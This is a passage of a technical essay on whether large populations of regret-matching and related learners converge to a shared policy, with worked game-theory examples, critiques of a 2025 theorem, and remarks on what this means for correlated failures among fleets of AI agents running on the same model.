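# Whether large populations of regret-matching learners converge to one policy, and what this means for correlated failures among AI agents

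## Regret, noisy choice and equilibrium in a large population

Regret matching is a method for learning a game by playing it repeatedly. After each round, an agent calculates how much better each of its other actions would have done so far, then favours the ones that would have done better. Variants of the method are part of Libratus, which reached superhuman play in two-player no-limit poker, and Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*).

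Those programs use the method to compute good play for two sides. In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a very large number of agents learn this way at once. They proved that under a softened form of the rule, the differences within such a population die out, so its members end up choosing their actions with the same probabilities. If that also holds for AI agents, it matters outside game theory, because companies run many agents on the same few models, and agents that behave alike might fail in the same ways.

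### Games, policies and populations

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's policy, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, gives the probability that the player picks each action. For example, "cooperate" is an action, and "cooperate 34% of the time, defect 66%" is a policy. Two players with the same policy can still take different actions in the same round.

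The large-population setting comes from *Modelling the Dynamics of Regret Minimization in Large Agent Populations* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2022). Every agent has the same actions and payoffs but keeps its own record of regrets. In each round, an agent plays against opponents drawn at random from the population, works out how its other actions would have done, and updates its regrets. The theory assumes infinitely many agents, while the simulations used 1,000, each facing 50 opponents per round. With enough random opponents, the differences between them average out, so each agent is in effect playing against the population's average policy.

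Hu and colleagues extended this to a network of populations, where agents in each population play against agents from neighbouring ones. Agents within a population still have the same available actions, payoffs and opponents. The population's heterogeneity is the spread in their regrets, and therefore in their policies.

### What regret matching guarantees

Suppose an agent has played t rounds, choosing action a_τ in round τ while its opponents did o_τ. Its regret for some action a is the average payoff that a would have earned against the same opponents, minus the average payoff the agent did earn:

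$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big[u(a, o_\tau) - u(a_\tau, o_\tau)\big]$$

The rule now usually called regret matching sets negative regrets to zero and plays each action with probability proportional to its remaining regret. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2 for three actions, the agent plays them with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 0. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) showed that an agent who follows this rule has no regret in the long run, whatever its opponents do. This means that its long-run average payoff is at least as high as if it had played any one action throughout.

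Their main theorem concerns a slightly different rule. An agent that has just played action j calculates, for each alternative k, how much more it would have gained by playing k every time it played j. It switches to k with a probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise plays j again. If all the players follow this rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

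A correlated equilibrium can be described using a referee, who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that every player knows and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A traffic light acts as the referee for two drivers at a crossing. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, is the special case where the instructions to different players are statistically independent. The proportional rule leads only to a larger set, the coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player can gain by committing to a fixed action before hearing the instruction, but a player might still gain by disobeying after hearing it.

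Both guarantees are about averages over the whole history of play, and an average can settle while the policy keeps changing. Someone who plays rock for a hundred rounds, then paper for a hundred, then scissors for a hundred has played each a third of the time without ever having a policy of one third each. Hart and Mas-Colell say explicitly that even the average need not settle, because it can approach a set without approaching any single point in it. Under their switching rule, the record of play either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes or keeps leaving the set of correlated equilibria forever, by ever smaller distances.

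Cai (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, found numerically that several regret-matching variants in practical use do not settle even in a game with three actions per player. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a game in which one variant converges to a single Nash equilibrium if the two players take turns updating, but never reaches it from the same starting point if they update simultaneously.

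Even when policies settle, they can take a long time. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-player games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In these games, average play gets close to a coarse correlated equilibrium fairly fast, but the policies themselves can need exponentially many rounds to come near a Nash equilibrium. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that a newer variant does settle on one Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game given by a payoff matrix. Whether policies settle depends on the variant, the game and the order of updates, and can't be determined from the no-regret guarantee alone. A theorem about the policies themselves, such as the 2025 one, is therefore a stronger kind of result than the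 classical ones.

### Softmax choice and quantal response equilibrium

Wang and colleagues replaced the proportional rule with a softmax, and Hu and colleagues call the outcome smooth regret matching. The agent plays action a with probability

$$x(a) = \frac{\exp[\lambda R(a)]}{\sum_b \exp[\lambda R(b)]}$$

Actions with higher regret still get more probability, but negative regrets now count as well, and every action keeps a probability above zero. The parameter λ sets how strongly regret affects the choice. At λ = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and when λ is large it almost always picks the action with the highest regret.

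Both papers call λ the "temperature", which may mislead readers who know the term from language models, because a higher λ makes choices less random and a higher temperature in a language model makes them more random. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) calls it precision, and "choice precision" is the better name. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value such as λ = 1 means little unless the payoffs are also given.

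An action's regret is the average payoff it would have earned minus the average payoff the agent actually earned. The subtracted term is the same for every action, and subtracting the same constant from every entry doesn't change a softmax. So, apart from the agent's initial regrets, smooth regret matching amounts to a softmax over the average payoff each action would have earned.

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) studied equilibrium among players who make mistakes and expect others to make them. In the softmax version of a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player's choice probabilities are a softmax of their actions' expected payoffs, given the other players' probabilities. The more payoff a mistake loses, the less often players make it. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that, as the errors shrink to zero,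 the softmax version approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria.

If a population of smooth regret matchers settles down, each action's average payoff approaches its payoff against the settled population, and everyone plays a softmax of those payoffs. The settled state is therefore a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). This argument does not show that the population settles.

### An example: the prisoner's dilemma

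Both research groups simulated this version of the prisoner's dilemma, among other games, at λ = 1. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 2 |
| Defect | 8 | 2 |

Take one population whose members meet at random, and let p be the chance that a member cooperates. Cooperating earns 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p on average. Defecting earns 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p. Defection is ahead by 2p, so in a QRE

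$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(2\lambda p)}$$

As p goes from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to 1 while the right side starts at 1/2 and falls, so they cross exactly once. They cross at p ≈ 0.34 when λ = 1 and at p ≈ 0.11 when λ = 10.

If everyone starts at 50% cooperation, with no prior regrets and λ = 1, cooperating would earn 4 in the first round and defecting 5. Defection's lead of 1 reduces cooperation to 1/(1 + e), about 27%. Against this less cooperative population, defection leads by only 0.54, so its average lead over the two rounds falls to 0.77 and cooperation rises to 32%. The next two rounds give just under and just over 33%, and cooperation continues to rise slowly towards 34%.

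The agents still have regret at that point. An agent that cooperates 34% of the time earns about 0.23 less per round than it would by always defecting, and this shortfall never goes away. With λ fixed, smooth regret matching lacks the no-regret guarantee of the proportional rule. The shortfall shrinks as λ rises, to about 0.02 at λ = 10.

These payoffs are also slightly unusual because, against a defector, cooperating and defecting both give a payoff of 2. If one player defects for certain, anything the other does is therefore a best response, so mutual defection is not the only Nash equilibrium, although Hu and colleagues describe it that way. The advantage of defecting is proportional to p, so it shrinks as cooperation becomes rare. That is why a tenth of the choices are still cooperative at λ = 10. In the more typical dilemma that Goeree and colleagues work through, with payoffs of 7,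 0, 12 and 4, defecting is always better by at least 4. Cooperation there is already down to about 15% at λ = 0.4 and is close to zero at λ = 4.

The equilibria can also depend on who plays whom. Suppose the agents form two populations, and each agent plays only against members of the other one. At λ = 1, both populations still cooperate 34% of the time. At λ = 10, there is still an equilibrium in which both cooperate equally often, but there are also equilibria in which one population cooperates about half the time and the other almost never. Agents with the same payoffs and learning rule can therefore have very different policies if they belong to different populations.

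At λ = 1, two agents from the single population have identical policies but draw their actions independently. Both cooperate with probability 0.34² and both defect with probability 0.66², so they take the same action about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for two agents flipping fair coins. At λ = 10 they take the same action about 81% of the time, because the shared policy is closer to a fixed choice. The draws are independent in both cases, so if cooperating counted as a failure, the correlation between the two agents' failures would be zero.

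### What a deployed AI agent consists of

The agents in these models consist of only a short list of regrets and a formula. An AI agent built on a language model has more parts. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training produced, and all copies of a model normally use the same ones. Its instructions are text from the company or person deploying it that sets out its job and limits. Its context is everything else the model is given at that moment, such as the conversation so far, documents, and the output of tools it has used. Many agents also have a memory, usually notes from earlier sessions that the software copies back into the context.

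Finally, the software samples the model's output at random. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The temperature setting divides the scores before the softmax, so it corresponds to 1/λ. An agent's policy is the resulting set of probabilities over actions in a given situation. Two agents with the same weights can have different policies because their instructions, contexts or memories differ. Even when these are all the same, the agents can act differently because the random draws differ.

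Deployed AI agents also learn differently from regret matchers. A regret matcher changes its policy after every round, based on its own record. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer retrains it, so between training runs an agent can change only through its context and memory.

Hu and colleagues studied agents that start out different and become alike by learning. A fleet is a group of many deployed agents on the same or closely related models. Its agents are alike from the first day because they run on copies of the same weights. Can we learn anything about fleets from the theorem? And if the agents in a fleet do share a policy, however they came to share it, will they fail at the same time?

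## The case that common feedback makes learners alike

If all agents in a population have the same payoffs and face the same opponents, each round gives them the same evidence about which action has the higher payoff. Their initial differences make up a shrinking share of their records, and eventually they choose the same way. Hu and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their theorem. An example with two agents and two actions is enough to show how it works.

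### Two agents and two actions

Suppose the actions are heads and tails. Agents with different policies earn different amounts in a round, so their new regrets differ. But the gap between an agent's two regrets doesn't depend on what the agent earned, because that amount cancels in the subtraction. Each round therefore contributes the same amount to every agent's gap, the payoff of heads minus the payoff of tails.

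Under smooth regret matching with two actions, this gap G determines the whole policy, since the probability of heads is 1/(1 + exp(−λG)). Count an agent's starting gap as if it were the record of one earlier round, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the payoff differences in the rounds that follow. Then

$$G_t = \frac{G_1 + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{t-1}}{t}$$

Two agents in the same population share all the d's and differ only in G₁, so their disagreement at time t is their starting disagreement divided by t, regardless of the game or how the opponents behave.

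Suppose λ = 1. One agent starts with regrets of 3 for heads and 1 for tails, and the other with 1 and 3, so their gaps are +2 and −2. They play heads 88% and 12% of the time. If heads and tails have equal payoffs in every round, the gaps at t = 20 are +0.1 and −0.1, and the agents play heads about 52.5% and 47.5% of the time. If the payoff for heads is instead 1 higher than for tails in every round, the gaps at t = 20 are 1.05 and 0.85. The agents then play heads 74% and 70% of the time, and both frequencies approach 73%.

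λ affects how fast policies converge but not how fast regrets do. At λ = 10, two agents with regret gaps of ±0.1 still play heads 73% and 27% of the time, and their policies take until t = 200 to get as close as they were at t = 20 with λ = 1. Agents who respond sharply to small payoff differences can behave very differently even when their records are nearly the same.

### The same result for learners who form beliefs

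Economists studied this effect earlier in smooth fictitious play, a learning rule in which an agent counts how often its opponents have chosen each action and uses those frequencies to predict what they will do next. The agent then sets the probability of each of its own actions using a softmax, or a similar smooth function, of the payoffs it expects.

Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, asked whether such agents come to agree if each one sees only its own matches. Their simplest model has two populations of equal size, and in every round each agent plays a randomly chosen member of the other population. They proved that, whatever the population size, all the agents in a population end up with the same beliefs with probability 1. The agents face different opponents from the same pool, so in the long run they observe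 the same frequencies of actions.

Agents take longer to agree when they learn from private samples, because differences due to luck fade only as 1/√t, while differences in starting records fade as 1/t. Suppose an agent meets one opponent per round and heads is equally likely to pay 1 more or 1 less than tails. Leaving aside its starting record, the agent's average payoff gap after t rounds typically differs from the true value of zero by about 1/√t. After 20 rounds the difference is 0.22, which shifts the agent's policy by five or six percentage points at λ = 1. The typical shift is still one percentage point after about 600 rounds.

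Agents in a single population never play against themselves, so each faces a slightly different set of opponents. Fudenberg and Takahashi proved that beliefs still converge if the number of agents is greater than K + 1, where K is the steepest slope of the function from beliefs to choices. They tested this condition on a game in which both players get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, with a choice precision of 7, which makes K equal to 3.5. With three agents, the beliefs did not converge. The median gap between the most different beliefs was 0.46 after 10,000 periods and about the same after 100,000. Two agents had in effect specialized in opposite actions, and the third was in between. With five or more agents, the differences shrank, though slowly.

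In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023) studied very large populations linked in a network. Each agent observes the average policy of every neighbouring population, so chance differences between private samples do not affect beliefs. The variance of beliefs then falls steadily to zero in every such network game. The researchers also proved convergence to a QRE in competitive networks, and in coordination networks where each connected part is a star, with one central population linked to all the others.

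These belief results are very closely related to the 2025 theorem, although Hu and colleagues call them "weakly related work" in their paper. The average payoff an action would have earned against past opponents equals its expected payoff against the frequencies of their past play. As the previous section explained, smooth regret matching is a softmax over those average payoffs once the starting regrets have faded. So a smooth regret matcher and a smooth fictitious player with the same λ and the same observations end up choosing the same way. The 2025 theorem adds arbitrary starting regrets, including ones that no belief about the opponents could produce, and it covers cooperative games on networks of any shape. But we shouldn't count it as independent evidence that a quite different kind of learner also becomes uniform.

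### How the 2025 proof works

The mathematical tools came from Wang and colleagues, who had described a single population of regret matchers by the distribution of regrets across its members. They used the master equation from statistical physics to track how many agents enter and leave each possible combination of regrets. Their equation predicted the average policy and average regrets in simulations well, including the oscillations in rock-paper-scissors at λ = 5, but they did not prove that the agents' differences disappear.

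In the network model of Hu and colleagues, an agent uses one policy against all the neighbouring populations, and its payoff is the average over them. After round t its regrets change by

$$R \leftarrow R + \frac{1}{t}(r - R)$$

where r is the list of its regrets from that round alone. This is the usual way of updating an average: the new entry gets a weight of 1/t and the old average keeps the rest.

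With infinitely many agents, it is easier to follow the density p(R, t), the share of the population whose regrets are close to R at time t. If time runs continuously, the density obeys

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot\left[p\,\frac{\bar r - R}{t}\right]$$

where r̄ is the population's average regret from the current round. Physicists call this a continuity equation and use it for fluids whose total amount stays constant. Here the agents are the fluid, and (r̄ − R)/t is the velocity of those with regrets R. All of them move towards the same target r̄, and the ones furthest away move fastest, so the population contracts as it moves.

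The rate of contraction follows in two steps. The population's mean regret R̄ moves at (r̄ − R̄)/t. Subtracting this from an individual agent's velocity gives the rate at which the agent's deviation from the mean changes, which is minus the deviation divided by t. The target r̄ has dropped out. Each deviation therefore shrinks as 1/t, and the variance, an average of squared deviations, shrinks as

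$$\text{Var}(t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{t^2}$$

where σ² is the variance at t = 1. By t = 10, a hundredth of it is left. The result doesn't depend on the payoffs, the number of actions or the shape of the network.

The mean is harder to follow because it depends on the spread. Suppose half of a population has a gap of 4 in favour of heads and the other half has a gap of 0. At λ = 1 they play heads 98% and 50% of the time, so the average is 74%. If everyone had the mean gap of 2, the average would be 88%. Neighbouring populations respond to the average policy, so a diverse population can push them in a different direction from a uniform one with the same mean. Hu and colleagues use a method called moment closure, which approximates this effect with a correction proportional to the variance and ignores finer details of the distribution. The approximation improves as the agents become alike, so it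 should not undermine conclusions about the very long run. It can matter early on, when a population may be heading towards one of several equilibria. The next section describes a stag hunt in which the initial spread decides the outcome.

### From a common policy to an equilibrium

Agents can all have the same policy while that policy keeps changing, so Hu and colleagues needed a second argument to prove that it settles. That argument uses the softmax rule.

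They first replaced t with its logarithm, τ = ln t. Each round counts for less than the one before, so it takes ten times as many rounds to change an average at round 1,000 as at round 100. Measured in τ, the learning no longer slows down. Once the differences between agents are negligible, the shared policy x follows

$$\frac{dx_a}{d\tau} = x_a\Big[\lambda\big(u_a - \textstyle\sum_b x_b u_b\big) - \big(\ln x_a - \sum_b x_b\ln x_b\big)\Big]$$

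where u_a is the payoff of action a against the neighbours' current policies. The part multiplied by λ makes an action more common if it earns more than the agent's average. The logarithms push the other way, making rare actions more common and common ones rarer. The two parts balance when x_a is proportional to exp(λu_a) for every action, which is the definition of a QRE.

This equation had already appeared in work on smooth Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and chooses by a softmax over those estimates. Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that it converges in two classes of games, and Hu and colleagues applied those results to their own case.

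In a weighted zero-sum game, the populations' payoffs always sum to zero once each population's payoffs are multiplied by its own fixed positive weight. In these games, the policies converge to a single quantal response equilibrium (QRE) from any starting point.

In a weighted potential game, whenever an agent gains by changing its own policy, a single function of all the agents' policies rises in proportion to that gain. Agents may still prefer different local maxima of this function. There may be several quantal response equilibria (QREs), and the theorem guarantees only that the policies approach a connected set of them.

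The last step links the population, whose members still differ somewhat at any finite time, to the equation above, in which those differences have vanished. Hu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Horst Thieme about systems whose laws of motion gradually approach a fixed law. Under suitable conditions, such a system either converges to an equilibrium of the fixed law or keeps moving around a closed chain of those equilibria. Hu and colleagues do not explain why the second outcome is impossible. This looks like an omission they could repair, because a single equilibrium that attracts every path rules out such a chain, and so does a quantity that rises along every path.

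Outside these two classes, agents can agree with each other forever without settling on a fixed policy. Fudenberg and Takahashi give an example for belief learners, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which losing costs more than winning earns. When choices are sufficiently precise, everyone's beliefs become the same, but the population then cycles through the three actions indefinitely. Smooth regret matchers do the same once their starting regrets have faded. Because learning slows down, each cycle takes several times as many rounds as the last. Comparing the agents with one another at a single time would not reveal that their shared behavior is changing.

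### The simulations

Hu and colleagues simulated six games between two populations of 100 agents, with λ = 1 and 50 runs for each setting. The table shows the QREs that follow from their payoffs, each given as the two populations' probabilities of choosing the first action.

| Game | Class | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | zero-sum | 54% | 31% |
| Asymmetric matching pennies | weighted zero-sum | 32% | 54% |
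| Rock-paper-scissors | zero-sum | 33% | 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | potential | 34% | 34% |
| Stag hunt | potential | 2% | 2% |
| Battle of the sexes, if both prefer action 1 | potential | almost 100% | 99% |
| Battle of the sexes, mixed | potential | 63% | 37% |
| Battle of the sexes, if both prefer action 2 | potential | 1% | almost 0% |

In every game the average policies approached a QRE. In the battle of the sexes, where two populations want to coordinate but disagree about which action to coordinate on, the starting regrets determined which QRE they reached.

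The theorem implies that agents within a population end up with the same policy, but it implies little about agents in different populations. The table shows this for asymmetric matching pennies, where every agent in one population ends up playing heads 32% of the time and every agent in the other 54%. The two populations receive different feedback because they have different payoffs and opponents.

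Hu and colleagues also plotted the full distribution of regrets for the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, with the initial regrets in several separate clusters. They report that in the battle of the sexes, all the agents in each population had the same regret by step 14. A variance that falls as 1/t² would still be about half a percent of its initial value at that step, so the regrets probably looked identical only because the plot couldn't show such small differences.

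A further test used the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors on larger networks, which mixed local links with a few long-range ones. Populations with more varied starting regrets took longer to become uniform, as the theory predicts. If deviations shrink as 1/t, doubling all of them doubles the time they take to fall below any given threshold.

All of these simulations used the softmax rule, identical agents and shared feedback. They support the mathematics under the paper's assumptions but can't show what happens when those assumptions fail.

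### What has to be the same

The two-agent example helps to show what each assumption contributes.

- The agents need the same payoffs and the same λ. If heads pays 0.5 more than tails, an agent with λ = 1 plays heads 62% of the time and one with λ = 10 plays it 99% of the time, however long they learn. Fudenberg and Takahashi allowed for agents with different choice rules in their two-population model. Beliefs still converged, but agents with the same beliefs and different rules have different policies.

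- They need the same feedback, or at least feedback from the same source. In the 2025 model every member of a population plays against the average of the same neighbours. If some members always met cooperative opponents and others always met hostile ones, their payoff differences would never match, and neither would their policies.

- They need to know what the actions they didn't choose would have paid. Otherwise an agent's record depends on its own choices, and two agents who start out differently collect different evidence. Hu and colleagues note that differences generally persist under Q-learning and Cross learning, two rules in which an agent learns from the payoff of the action it took. Hart and Mas-Colell describe a partial remedy for regret matching, in which a player estimates what an action would have paid from the rounds in which it did play that action. Those estimates are still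 private samples.

- They give every past round equal weight. If feedback is exactly the same for everyone, this isn't essential: agents who gave each new round a fixed weight of 10% would forget their initial differences even faster in the long run. But if each agent has its own sample of opponents, equal weighting is what makes luck average out. Agents who always give the latest round a weight of 10% never stop reacting to their own recent luck, so some differences remain.

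- The population is infinitely large. This assumption seems to be the easiest to relax. The belief learners of Fudenberg and Takahashi needed only five agents in a single population, in a game where three were too few. That number does rise with choice precision, because the slope K rises with it.

In Hu and colleagues' model, each agent updates only its own record. The agents don't have to communicate, imitate one another or start with similar policies. They become alike only because they observe similar things and respond to them in similar ways.

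### Does any choice rule work?

Hu and colleagues make a much broader claim than the one they prove for softmax agents. They write that the agents will converge to the same policy "no matter what action selection function agents adopt", although elsewhere they require the function to be smooth. They also say the variance result covers traditional regret matching and two of its refinements.

The problem is in an early step of the proof. To derive the continuity equation, Hu and colleagues replace each agent's regret with the population average r̄. This removes the part of regret that depends on what the agent's own policy earned, so they assume away one of the differences between agents that they set out to track.

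Under softmax, the shortcut does not affect the main conclusion. The paper's derivation of the policy equation, later in the appendix, includes the missing term and shows that it cancels. The regrets still converge, though possibly slightly more slowly than the variance law predicts, with differences of up to order (ln t)/t rather than 1/t.

Under the proportional rule of Hart and Mas-Colell, the missing term does not cancel. An agent with regrets of 3 and 1 plays the first action 75% of the time, but with regrets of 12 and 10 it does so about 55% of the time, although the gap is 2 in both cases. The rule is also discontinuous where no regret is positive. Its formula then divides zero by zero, and Hart and Mas-Colell let the player choose arbitrarily.

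This break is enough to make the general claim false, as matching pennies between two large populations shows. One side wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they don't. In each population, half the agents start with regrets of 3 for heads and 1 for tails, and the other half with 1 and 3. Under the proportional rule, the first half play heads 75% of the time and the second half 25%, so each population plays heads 50% of the time on average. Against such opponents, heads, tails and any mixture of them all earn zero, so every new regret is zero and the old regrets shrink to 3/t and 1/t.

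The variance of the regrets falls as σ²/t², as the theorem predicts. But the ratio of 3/t to 1/t is always 3 to 1, so the agents' policies never change. Half of each population plays heads 75% of the time, and the other half 25%. With the same starting regrets, softmax agents at λ = 1 would be within about five percentage points of one another by t = 20.

The example relies on an exact balance between the two halves, so it doesn't tell us how long differences would last in a typical game. But the weakness isn't limited to this example, because the proportional rule eventually drives all positive regret to zero, and near zero, tiny differences in regret can produce large differences in policy. An agent with regrets of 0.003 for heads and 0.001 for tails plays heads 75% of the time, while an agent with those two regrets swapped plays heads 25% of the time.

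Requiring the rule to be smooth doesn't rescue the claim either. Suppose action A always pays 1 and action B always pays 0, and agents choose A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[10(R(B)+0.5)]}$$

An agent that almost always plays A has a regret of about −1 for B, so the formula makes it choose A 99% of the time. One that almost always plays B has a regret of about 0 for B, so the formula makes it choose A less than 1% of the time. Both agents keep playing this way indefinitely. Nobody would design a learner that ignores a large regret for not playing A, as the second agent does. But the rule is smooth, and the two agents never converge only because of the term that the proof leaves out.

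Agents do become alike under any continuous rule that depends only on the differences between regrets, provided they all use the same rule. The refinements Hu and colleagues mention need a separate proof. One of them, regret matching plus, resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so it doesn't follow the update they used to derive the variance law.

### How much do starting regrets count?

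The variance law describes a gradual decline, but the update that Hu and colleagues print implies an immediate one. In round 1 the weight 1/t equals 1, so the update R + (r − R)/t gives r, the regret from that round alone, and erases the agent's starting regrets. The payoff difference between any two actions in that round was the same for every agent, so softmax agents would all have the same policy after one update, however different they were before.

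The paper is inconsistent about the agents' starting regrets. Its printed algorithm starts every agent with zero regret and an arbitrary policy, and one of the proofs also assumes zero starting regrets, which would make the initial variance zero. In the simulations, however, the agents start with varied regrets and take many steps to become uniform, so the code presumably gives the starting regrets some weight. Counting them as one earlier round, as in the two-agent example above, is enough to recover the 1/t decline. This correction doesn't change the theorem's conclusion, but the speed of convergence depends on how much weight the starting regrets get, which the paper doesn't state.

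Hu, Soh and Piliouras handled the same issue more carefully. Their agents begin with a belief that counts as much as w observed rounds, and the variance after t rounds is

$$\text{Var}(t) = \left(\frac{w+1}{w+t+1}\right)^2\sigma^2$$

(The paper's symbol for this weight is λ, which here is unrelated to choice precision.) If w = 100, the agents' beliefs after 20 rounds are still about 83% as far apart as at the start, and the differences take about 900 rounds to shrink to a tenth of their initial size. The variance still goes to zero eventually, but a population of confident agents can remain diverse for as long as anyone is likely to observe it.

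Hu, Soh and Piliouras assume that all agents are equally confident, but Fudenberg and Takahashi simulated what happens when one is much more confident than the rest. Four agents played a game that pays 1 to both players if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Three of them initially expected action A, each giving that belief the weight of one observation, and the fourth expected action B. The agents came to agree in nearly every run, but the action they agreed on depended on how confident the fourth agent was. When its belief had the weight of only three or four observations, the group almost always settled on A. At about 15 observations, the group was equally likely to settle on either action, and above that it usually settled on B.

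## The case that learners stay different

Whether agents become alike depends partly on how they record payoffs. In the two-agent example above, each agent averages its payoffs, so starting disagreements fade. Several standard learning rules add payoffs up instead, so a starting difference between the agents' totals never shrinks.

If the same two agents, with starting gaps of +2 and −2 between heads and tails, instead choose by a softmax over their running totals with λ = 1, they begin by playing heads 88% and 12% of the time. If heads and tails always pay the same, they will still play heads at those rates after a million rounds. If heads pays 1 more in every round, the gaps at t = 20 are 21 and 17, and both agents play heads almost always. The gaps still differ by 4, but this now has little effect on the agents' choices. Running totals therefore preserve diversity only where neither action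 has a lasting advantage.

### Drivers with different habits

In a congestion game, advantages tend to cancel out. If one of two roads is quicker, drivers move to it until it isn't. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, studied a very large population of drivers who choose by running totals, a rule known as multiplicative weights. The drivers differ in their starting policies and in how fast they learn. If drivers of type i take road 1 with probability x_i, their next policy is

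$$x_i' = \frac{x_i}{x_i + (1-x_i)\exp[a_i(X-b)]}$$

where a_i is their learning rate, X is the share of all traffic on road 1, and b is the share at which the two roads cost the same. If road 1 is too busy, X is above b and every type uses it less. Once X equals b, nobody's policy changes.

That condition fixes only the average. With b = 0.3, every driver might take road 1 on 30% of trips, or about 30% of drivers might take it almost always and the rest almost never. There are infinitely many resting states, and the starting policies determine which one the population reaches. In one of the paper's examples, half the drivers start at 20% with a learning rate of 1, and the other half start at 60% with a learning rate of 3. By the formula, they come to rest at about 17% and 43%. The two halves would still differ if everyone had a learning rate of 1, coming to rest at about 13% and 47%.

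This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that learners who get the same feedback become alike. All the drivers face the same traffic and learn the travel time on both roads, so private samples and missing information can't explain why they stay different.

Bielawski and colleagues proved that the population settles whenever all learning rates are below 8. If b isn't one half and the learning rates are high enough, the traffic becomes chaotic. Some starting points then lead to paths that come arbitrarily close together and separate again, infinitely often. Fast learners overshoot because too many of them leave the busy road at once. Adding traffic has the same effect as faster learning because it makes the differences in travel time larger. Even so, the long-run average share on road 1 is still b and the average travel time is the same on both roads, so someone looking only at the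 averages could think the population was in equilibrium.

The chaos comes from learning steps that stay large, not from diversity, since earlier research also found it among identical drivers. Smooth regret matching takes ever smaller steps, so this kind of instability should die out.

### Cross learners

In Cross learning, one of the oldest models of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps no record except its current policy. When an action earns a payoff r between 0 and 1, the agent moves its probability of that action a fraction r of the way towards 1 and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) described a population of such agents by a distribution over policies and derived an equation for how that distribution changes. According to Bielawski and colleagues' summary of the results, the population's average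 policy approaches the Nash equilibria in certain potential games, while individual agents' policies can remain different from one another.

The reason is clear from the two-action case, which Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, worked through. If π is an agent's probability of choosing action 1, its expected change is

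$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \pi(1-\pi)(r_1 - r_2)$$

It follows that ln[π/(1 − π)], the logarithm of the agent's odds, changes at the rate r₁ − r₂. That rate is the same for every agent, so each agent's log-odds is its starting value plus a shared running total of r₁ − r₂, and the distance between two agents' log-odds never changes.

Cross learners therefore do become alike if one action stays better. In the paper's public goods game, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, and all the agents move towards defection. If the payoffs become equal, each agent stops wherever it is. The paper also notes that an agent that chooses an action exactly 0% or 100% of the time never changes, whatever the payoffs, so there are many resting states in which some agents always choose one action and the rest always choose the other. Where one action is better, these states are unstable, because an agent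 that chose it even 0.1% of the time would start to move towards it.

The equation tracks only the expected change and leaves out the randomness in which action each agent takes. With large steps, that randomness can make identical agents diverge. Suppose both actions always give a reward of 0.5 and every agent starts with a 50% chance of choosing action 1. After one round, that chance is 75% for agents who took action 1 and 25% for the others. Each agent is then more likely to repeat what it did, and after ten rounds most agents choose one of the two actions more than 95% of the time. In this example, the agents diverge because they learn only from the action they took.

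### Q-learners

For Q-learning, the evidence that agents stay different is weaker than the literature suggests. Q-learners, introduced above, choose by a softmax over their payoff estimates. After each round, an agent moves Q(a), its estimate for the action it took, a fixed fraction α of the way towards the payoff it received, and leaves the others alone. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, studied games in which everyone who takes an action in a given round gets the same payoff r(a). An agent's estimates then change at the expected rate

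$$\frac{dQ(a)}{dt} = \alpha\,x(a)\,[r(a) - Q(a)]$$

where x(a) is the agent's probability of taking the action. Softmax keeps x(a) above zero. So if the population's overall behavior settles, and the payoffs with it, every agent's estimates approach the same numbers and the differences disappear, even though α never shrinks.

Learners can take a long time to converge, because an agent that underrates an action rarely tries it. Suppose action A always has a payoff of 1 and action B always has a payoff of 0.5, with λ = 3 and α = 0.05, the settings in most of the paper's experiments. An agent with correct estimates plays A 82% of the time. An agent that is right about B but expects −1 from A plays A about 1% of the time, and needs more than 400 rounds on average before it plays A half the time.

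Two Q-learners with the same policy can also end up with different ones. Estimates of 1 and 0 for two actions give the same softmax policy as estimates of 5 and 4. Suppose both agents take the first action and receive 1, with α = 0.1. The first agent's estimate for that action stays at 1, while the second's falls from 5 to 4.6. At λ = 3, the first agent now chooses that action 95% of the time and the second chooses it 86% of the time.

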